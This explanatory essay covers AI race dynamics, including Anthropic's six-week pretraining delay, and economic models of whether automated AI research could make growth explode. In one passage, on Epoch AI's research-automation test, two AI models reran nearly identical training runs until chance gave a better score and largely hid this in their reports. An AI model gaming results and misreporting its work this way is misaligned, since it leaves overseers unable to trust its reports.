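Companies could also agree to slow down together, but antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding against their customers, makes this difficult. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An agreement to test for longer can be hard to distinguish from an agreement to charge more, since both may keep a cheaper product off the market.

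Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear and chemical industries. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can punish companies that break the rules. This suggests that AI companies would be more likely to keep their promises if a government could enforce them.

No such authority governs rival states, so an agreement between them has to give each side a reason to keep it. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. A promise of payment would not be credible, because the leader might stop paying later. Shared discoveries keep the other country strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. When the rewards of winning are high, such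 bargains can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how uncertain the technology is.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down alone in a small way, by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. No particular incident had prompted the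 delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland, who reported the estimate for the group, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so most of the work that leads to more capable systems went on.

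Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay would be short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likened Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

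If the aim was to gain time for the world, Anthropic gave up as much as six weeks of a narrow lead for a few days. That is to be expected when a company slows down part of its work and its rivals don't slow down at all. But the 2 to 3 days do not measure better security or alignment, which were Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay. Outsiders cannot easily check those benefits, or even whether the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of the forum post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they might be able to tell.

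The delay is consistent with the race models. In the public-information version of the 2013 model, a leader can be as careful as its lead allows, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic in September as the company winning the race. The models also help explain why Amodei rejects a full pause. Another reader of the forum post gave illustrative odds of 80% that AI goes well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a rival does. On those odds, stopping alone is a bad bet. The belief that rivals are more dangerous has the same effect as enmity in the 2013 model, and if every company holds it, all of them will keep going.

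### Can a leader raise standards?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a leading company can also start a "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the earlier example, the careless lab loses staff to the careful one, which makes carelessness less profitable.

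Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's recruiting. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. The mechanism also depends on what recruits can see. A published safety policy can attract them, but they cannot know before joining how thoroughly a company tests its models in private.

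Amodei concedes that a company has more influence when it leads but also speeds up the field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic prompts its rivals to raise their standards but also to race faster towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's own standards are far too low. In the 2013 model, the leader takes more risks when another team is close behind, so a company that enters a race to set an example can make the existing leader less careful.

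### Does talk of a race create one?

Askell and colleagues analysed companies as if they cared only about profit. They did not believe this was true of companies, and they warned that treating them this way can be self-fulfilling. In one version of their condition for cooperation, a lab is careful only if p, the probability it gives to its rival being careful, is above two thirds. A lab that puts p at 80% will be careful, but it will stop if constant talk of a race persuades it that p is only 50%. Its rival may reason the same way, and then neither will be careful.

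This can happen only when restraint and racing are both stable. When a careless lab gets 8 against a careful rival, carelessness is the better choice whatever anyone believes, and better talk would not help unless the payoffs also changed. So the objection is strongest at intermediate levels of danger. Race talk could also do harm by increasing enmity. In the two-team example without information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raised the probability of disaster from zero to 50%.

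Keeping quiet about competition would not be much safer, since companies that don't recognise a shared problem have no reason to negotiate. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs, including the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. The employees' statement describes intense competitive pressure, which could lower p, but it also helps correct such beliefs by showing each company that many people at its rivals want the option to slow down.

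## Why might automating research make growth explode?

If AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement might speed up the next, so a lead of a few months over rival developers would be worth far more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Much of the mathematics behind the idea comes from economists who were trying to explain why rich countries grow at a fairly steady pace.

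### From Solow to Jones

If a café buys its only barista a second espresso machine, it sells more coffee, but not twice as much, and a third machine adds even less. In 1956 Robert Solow built this observation into a model of a whole economy. In his model, investment makes people richer for a while, but because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, output per person can keep growing only if technology keeps improving. Solow assumed this improvement rather than explaining it.

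Paul Romer's 1990 model explained why technology improves. Only one barista can use an espresso machine at a time, but every café in the world can use the same recipe. A discovery can therefore raise output everywhere, and firms pay researchers to look for discoveries. In this model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number would double the growth rate.

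Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that history looked different. Rich countries had employed more and more researchers for decades without growing any faster. In Jones's model, this happens because ideas get harder to find:

- growth rate of technology = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β is above zero if each discovery makes the next one harder. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that the older theories are special cases. Setting both exponents to zero gives the steady progress that Solow assumed, and setting λ to 1 and β to 0 gives Romer's model.

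Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2. Each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it only a quarter as fast, so keeping up the pace takes four times as many researchers. If their number grows by 4% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 2% a year (4% × λ ÷ β). If their number stops growing, progress slows year after year. Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth*. Research drives the growth, but the growth lasts only as long as the supply of researchers keeps rising, which has depended on population and education.

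### When researchers multiply with technology

AI could remove that limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that many recent models take. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers is then C × A, where C is the amount of computing power, and Jones's equation becomes:

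- growth rate of technology = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as technology improves, even with no new chips. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. If they are equal, it stays constant. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. The later doublings then take this many months:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
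| β = 1.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |

In the first row, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. The total time is therefore finite, at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 times the first doubling, so under this equation infinitely many doublings would occur within 41 months. In the second row, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

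A process that fizzles out can still produce large gains quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became as good at research as experts while costing about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands. If such a jump cut the time for the first doubling in the second row to one month, ten doublings would take just over six years and make AI about a thousand times as efficient. So whether λ exceeds β determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not how far it goes before it slows.

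Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects technology to become infinite. An equation can describe part of a process well and fail later, as when an animal population grows exponentially until it runs short of food. Ord also argues that the standard equation makes infinite growth look too easy, because it treats improvement as continuous. An AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. If each cycle takes at least a month and adds a finite amount, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, so the total improvement by then is finite.

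That still allows growth faster than any exponential. A system whose ability started at 2 and squared every month would reach 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in four months, but its ability would still be finite on every date. For ability to become infinite by some date, the cycles would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks very unlikely. The difference between the two kinds of growth might not matter much to people living through it, though.

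### How the argument reached AI safety

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Jones's equation shows what this argument leaves out, which is that better designers may also face harder problems. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified a version of Good's argument. Computers were doubling in speed every couple of years. If computers did the research behind that improvement, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and computing power would become infinite within four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research (β = 0).

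Economic history offers some support for such loops. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied world population over the past million years and found that its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population heads towards infinity at a finite date. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company that buys more chips can run more copies of a model at once.

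Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of jumps between steady growth rates. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double every week to month. This pattern is a reason to take very fast growth seriously, but it rests on only two earlier jumps and doesn't require growth to keep accelerating after the next one.

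In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these ideas on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, perhaps within days or weeks. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms would sell to each other or copy, so that the whole economy would speed up together. They disagreed about how strong the feedback would be and whether it would happen inside a single project.

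Yudkowsky returned to the first question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He proposed studying the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He thought human evolution was evidence against steeply diminishing returns, since natural selection had produced large gains in ability without taking longer and longer to do so. But natural selection works very differently from a research laboratory, so the comparison gives no estimate of λ or β for AI.

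Tom Davidson brought the discussion back to economists' models in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that world output could plausibly grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, before 2100 if AI could replace human workers widely enough.

Trammell and Korinek survey the main growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, first issued in 2023. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth in nearly all of them, even without automated research. Suppose robots and factories worth €100 produce €40 of goods a year. Their owners reinvest €30, of which €10 replaces worn-out equipment, so the stock grows by 20% a year. In Solow's model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to use them. Here the machines also do the work, so the stock can keep growing at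 20%. If better technology raises output to €50 and the owners still reinvest three quarters of it, the stock grows by 27.5%.

Automating research would speed up this change, but Trammell and Korinek conclude that it may not be enough to cause it. Ideas may get harder to find too quickly, as in the second row of the table. An explosion in AI research might also not spread to most of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. If training on easily checked tasks such as programming mainly improved the narrow abilities, AI progress could accelerate for some time with little effect on economic growth.

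### A network of feedback loops

The model with a single technology leaves out much of what could speed up research. Better chips also let a company run more AI researchers, as does more money to buy them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore treat the economy as a network of sectors in which research or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Their model has two kinds of feedback:

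- **Technological.** Better software runs more AI researchers on the same chips. Some of them design better chips, which run more AI researchers.
- **Economic.** Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

Growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The formal condition uses a table of how much a 1% rise in each input speeds up the accumulation of every other input. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth explodes only if the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

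A simplified version with two research sectors shows how the loops add up. Let the total amount of AI labour be software efficiency × chip efficiency × number of chips. Write f for the share of research tasks that AI does in a sector, and r for λ ÷ β, which economists call the *returns to research effort*. If AI labour rises by 1%, research effort in that sector rises by f%, and its technology eventually rises by f × r%. Write e for the percentage by which output rises, and assume that spending on chips rises in proportion. The total strength is:

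- software f × r + hardware f × r + e

If the combined strength of the feedback loops is above 1, then 1% more AI labour eventually leads to more than another 1%, and growth accelerates. Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 3 for hardware. Fully automating software research gives a strength of 0.8, so progress would fizzle out. Automating 5% of hardware research adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which brings the total to only 0.95. If 1% more AI labour also raises output by 0.1%, the total reaches 1.05 and growth explodes, although none of the three loops could cause this alone.

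If AI does the same share f of tasks in software research, hardware research and production, the strength is f × (0.8 + 3 + 1), which exceeds 1 once f passes 21%. In the calibration by Davidson and colleagues, the threshold is lower, at about 13%. In another simulation, based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and automate 5% of tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

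The low threshold depends on a *Cobb-Douglas* production function, which the simplified version also uses. Under this assumption, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research effort by f%, however much AI labour there already is. If AI does 13% of the tasks and AI labour grows a millionfold, research effort rises about sixfold. This is a strong assumption, because a laboratory with unlimited help on 13% of its work would soon be waiting for people to finish the other 87%.

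Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a Cobb-Douglas function it equals 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. At 0.5, the paper's formula implies that automating 13% of tasks raises research effort by at most about a third, even with unlimited AI labour. The limit rises to 100 times the original effort when AI does 90% of the tasks, and to 10,000 times at 99%. This helps explain why Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The 13% figure is therefore better read as evidence that several weak feedback loops can add up than as a level of automation to watch for.

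The network is also relevant to the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. If returns to software research are above 1, fully automated software research could accelerate without help from the rest of the economy, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. If they are below 1, an explosion also needs better chips and more money, which is closer to Hanson's view. It would also be slower, because new chips can take years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

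### How high are the returns to software research?

On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If AI researchers become twice as efficient in the time it takes the research effort to double, r is 1. Above 1, fully automated research accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. Tadepalli collects the published estimates, including those by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Daniel Eth and Davidson, and adds a new one:

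| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else held research back, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about 18 months of full automation.

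The chess estimate depends heavily on the method. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years, and measured research effort by the number of tests the volunteers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, but a statistical model that allowed for random jumps gave 0.83. One such jump came in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. Simple division works only if both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, and AI research has changed a lot in the past few years.

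Data on the whole economy help even less. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to American productivity from 1948 to 2014 and got an r of about 0.25, meaning that productivity grew a quarter as fast as research effort. But productivity and the number of researchers were so closely correlated that it was impossible to estimate λ and β separately. By the usual statistical standards, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. People may have good reasons to believe Jones's equation, but these data provide little support for it.

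Tadepalli estimates r by dividing the recent growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. The computing power needed for a given task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. But laboratories also use chips for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs as a whole triple every year. With that figure and Tadepalli's rate of efficiency progress, r would fall to 0.84. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that even an r above 1 would not be enough to make growth explode if AI researchers needed more chips for experiments and could not make up for a shortage with more thinking.

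Tadepalli also objects to measuring researchers by a single number. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to both become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and take over the remaining tasks quickly enough that people don't slow down the rest. The central estimate of returns for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

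To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on which ranges a researcher considers plausible. An explosion occurred in none of the sets where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. Learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

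AI companies hold much of the data that could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they used to train their recent models, which would show how fast efficiency is improving. They also ask how each company divides its research budget among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public figures for the share spent on running these systems, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

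## What could keep AI-driven growth from exploding?

Suppose a café makes one coffee at a time. The barista takes a minute to prepare each cup, and then the machine takes a minute to brew it. A machine that brewed instantly would double output from 30 cups an hour to 60, but no machine could raise it further, because the barista would still need a minute for each cup.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution. Write h for human input and m for machine input, both starting at 1. If they have equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, then:

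- output = 2 ÷ (1/h + 1/m)

With h fixed at 1, doubling the machine input raises output by a third, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 82%. Even unlimited machine input only doubles output. If machines take over half of the work people used to do, those people can move to the other half. This doubles the human input there and raises the ceiling to four times the original output.

Bottlenecks also change what people spend money on. In this formula, machines earn half of all income at first, but only 9% once there is ten times as much machine input. William Baumol described the same pattern, now called *Baumol's cost disease*, in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, but their pay has to keep up with wages in industries that have become more productive, so concerts become relatively expensive. As more spending goes to work that improves slowly,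 growth in the whole economy slows too.

Computers fit the pattern. Charles Jones notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reports that the share of American business income that pays for information technology has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

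In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. They found that bottlenecks could hold back growth even after extensive automation, but that growth could explode if AI did all the work of producing goods and ideas.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how strong the bottlenecks are. In their model, every task is essential, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat those values as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because they also include the effect of firms reassigning tasks from people to machines.

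Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them at different dates. Its answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, because better machines add less and less to growth if they keep doing the same tasks.

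These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgment. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The model also gives a limit on what partial automation can achieve. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity, then:

- output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

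Software is about 2% of American GDP, and the work that people could do remotely on a computer is perhaps a third. The formula gives these gains in GDP:

| Elasticity | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The last column is too pessimistic because the calculation leaves the displaced workers, who earned half of all wages, idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%, though it would still happen only once.

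Growth can keep accelerating only if machines keep taking over new tasks. In the full model, higher output pays for more research, which improves machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti ran it with two rates of improvement:

- **Machines improve as they have in private business.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth.
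- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The slow forecast is closer to an explosion than it looks. Jones and Tonetti put the combined strength of the feedback loops at 0.95 for private business, just short of the threshold of 1. They also give an approximate formula:

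- strength ≈ (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

Firms automate about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which gives a strength of about 1 at an elasticity of 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.5, all else equal, the strength would be 1.3. Even at an elasticity of 0.95, growth approaches 19% a year, though this takes far longer than a century.

### Which tasks will stay human?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines could never do 5% of tasks, unlimited productivity at the other 95% would multiply output by 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

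Critics reply that the slow forecast results from the model's assumptions about human tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that in the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same way, whereas firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment and make up for the slow growth of human labour. Its parameters come from decades in which no machine could learn most office jobs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

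The critics are right that the past may be a poor guide to how fast AI will take over tasks. At first, that pace affects growth more than whether some tasks stay human forever. In the slow forecast, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. But in the fast forecast, growth either explodes before 2060 or falls back, depending on whether machines take over the last few tasks.

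### Why Acemoglu and GATE disagree

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over, roughly 5%, by the average cost saving, roughly 14%, to get a total gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much.

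Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached a very different conclusion with its model in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires AI to do 50–70% of them.

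The elasticity explains little of this disagreement. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that making 5% of the economy's work infinitely productive would raise output by only 8%, or less than 1% a year over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate is small mainly because it assumes AI takes over so little work, while GATE's is large because AI keeps taking over more work and the AI workforce can grow much faster than the human population.

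GATE also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, but firms take much longer to reorganise their work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe the GATE model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and they can't fully explain why investors spent so much less. When they added uncertain returns, benefits that AI developers cannot capture, and workers who cannot change tasks, growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. But GATE leaves out the robots needed for manual work and competition problems that could hold back the supply of AI labour. It also leaves out general productivity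 improvements, which would raise growth. GATE is better evidence that standard economic assumptions allow very fast growth than that such growth is close.

### Could chips hold back AI research?

How much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow automated AI research depends on how easily more thinking can replace them. In the table below, the number of chips stays fixed and research labour has a weight of 0.55, as in a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

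| Elasticity between labour and chips | Research speed if labour doubles | Research speed if labour grows a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 1.5× | 2,000× |

A company could struggle to tell from its own recent history whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 1, because both values predict almost the same result when labour doubles. But the two values have completely different implications for whether an intelligence explosion happens.

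Published estimates conflict. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimated the elasticity in two ways, using data from four AI companies. When it measured chips by their total computing power, the elasticity was well above 1, so labour could replace chips easily. The elasticity was close to zero when it instead measured chips by how many experiments they could run on models as large as the leading ones. The results differed because the leading models had grown so much that each such experiment used far more computing power. The dispute depends partly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If an idea's success in a small model reliably predicts its success in a large one, clever researchers can save a lot of computing power.

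Laboratories may face bottlenecks other than chips. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, has applied the same reasoning to programming. If researchers spend half their time on essential work other than coding, even instant coding would at most double their output.

### Has AI already sped up research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

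From this, the AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026. The group now expects that, unless developers deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones.

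METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. For that range, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.2 to 2.4 times. The estimate drops from 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

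AI's share of the credit for the speedup also depends on how much came from extra chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers would buy more computing power for their experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research chips both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase. On this basis, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. AI may still have been the reason for buying the chips, so the split matters most for predicting future progress. A shortage of chips, or a law restricting them, could slow research even as AI researchers improve.

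A test of AI working alone gave a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each received 3,000 hours on specialised chips.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and largely hid this in their reports. Two newer models, which had probably seen the published method during training, did better but didn't fully match it. This suggests that they still had difficulty carrying out a research idea, as well as coming up with one.

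This does not contradict METR. An AI that cannot finish a research project alone can still write code and run experiments for people who choose the ideas, and that may be enough to double their pace. Epoch AI's test covers a single invention, so it doesn't establish how often models would succeed at others. People still had to check the models' results in that test, which is itself a bottleneck.

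### What do national statistics show?

Signs of an approaching explosion might show up in economic data beforehand. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests. If computers could easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should accelerate, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up more and more of the capital stock. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

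Later data are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but most of that period predates generative AI. Furman's *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of American GDP, while other private investment has fallen slightly as a share of GDP since 2024. Productivity has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mainly to causes that came before generative AI, and find that AI's effect has been small so far.

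Furman estimates that the data centre boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1% of GDP went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The effect rises to about 0.6% if it includes the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices. These estimates come from a Federal Reserve model and cover only demand, which construction raises whether or not the data centres prove useful. They are therefore little guide to how productive AI will make the economy. Furman sees early signs of a productivity gain, but calls them "debatable and not large".

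AI could be dangerous even if it had little effect on GDP. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can do great damage. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to GDP, but someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the whole financial system.

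## How do economists weigh the gains from AI against catastrophe?

Suppose people could use an AI that would either multiply everyone's consumption by ten or kill everyone. Whether they should use it depends on the odds and on how much better life gets when people can consume ten times as much. Economists usually assume that each extra euro matters less than the one before, but disagree about how quickly the benefit shrinks.

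Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, showed that this disagreement largely decides the answer. American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. So let present life be worth 6 units, death 0, and present consumption 1. Here are two common ways to value a life with consumption c:

- logarithmic utility: 6 + ln c
- risk aversion of 2: 7 − 1/c

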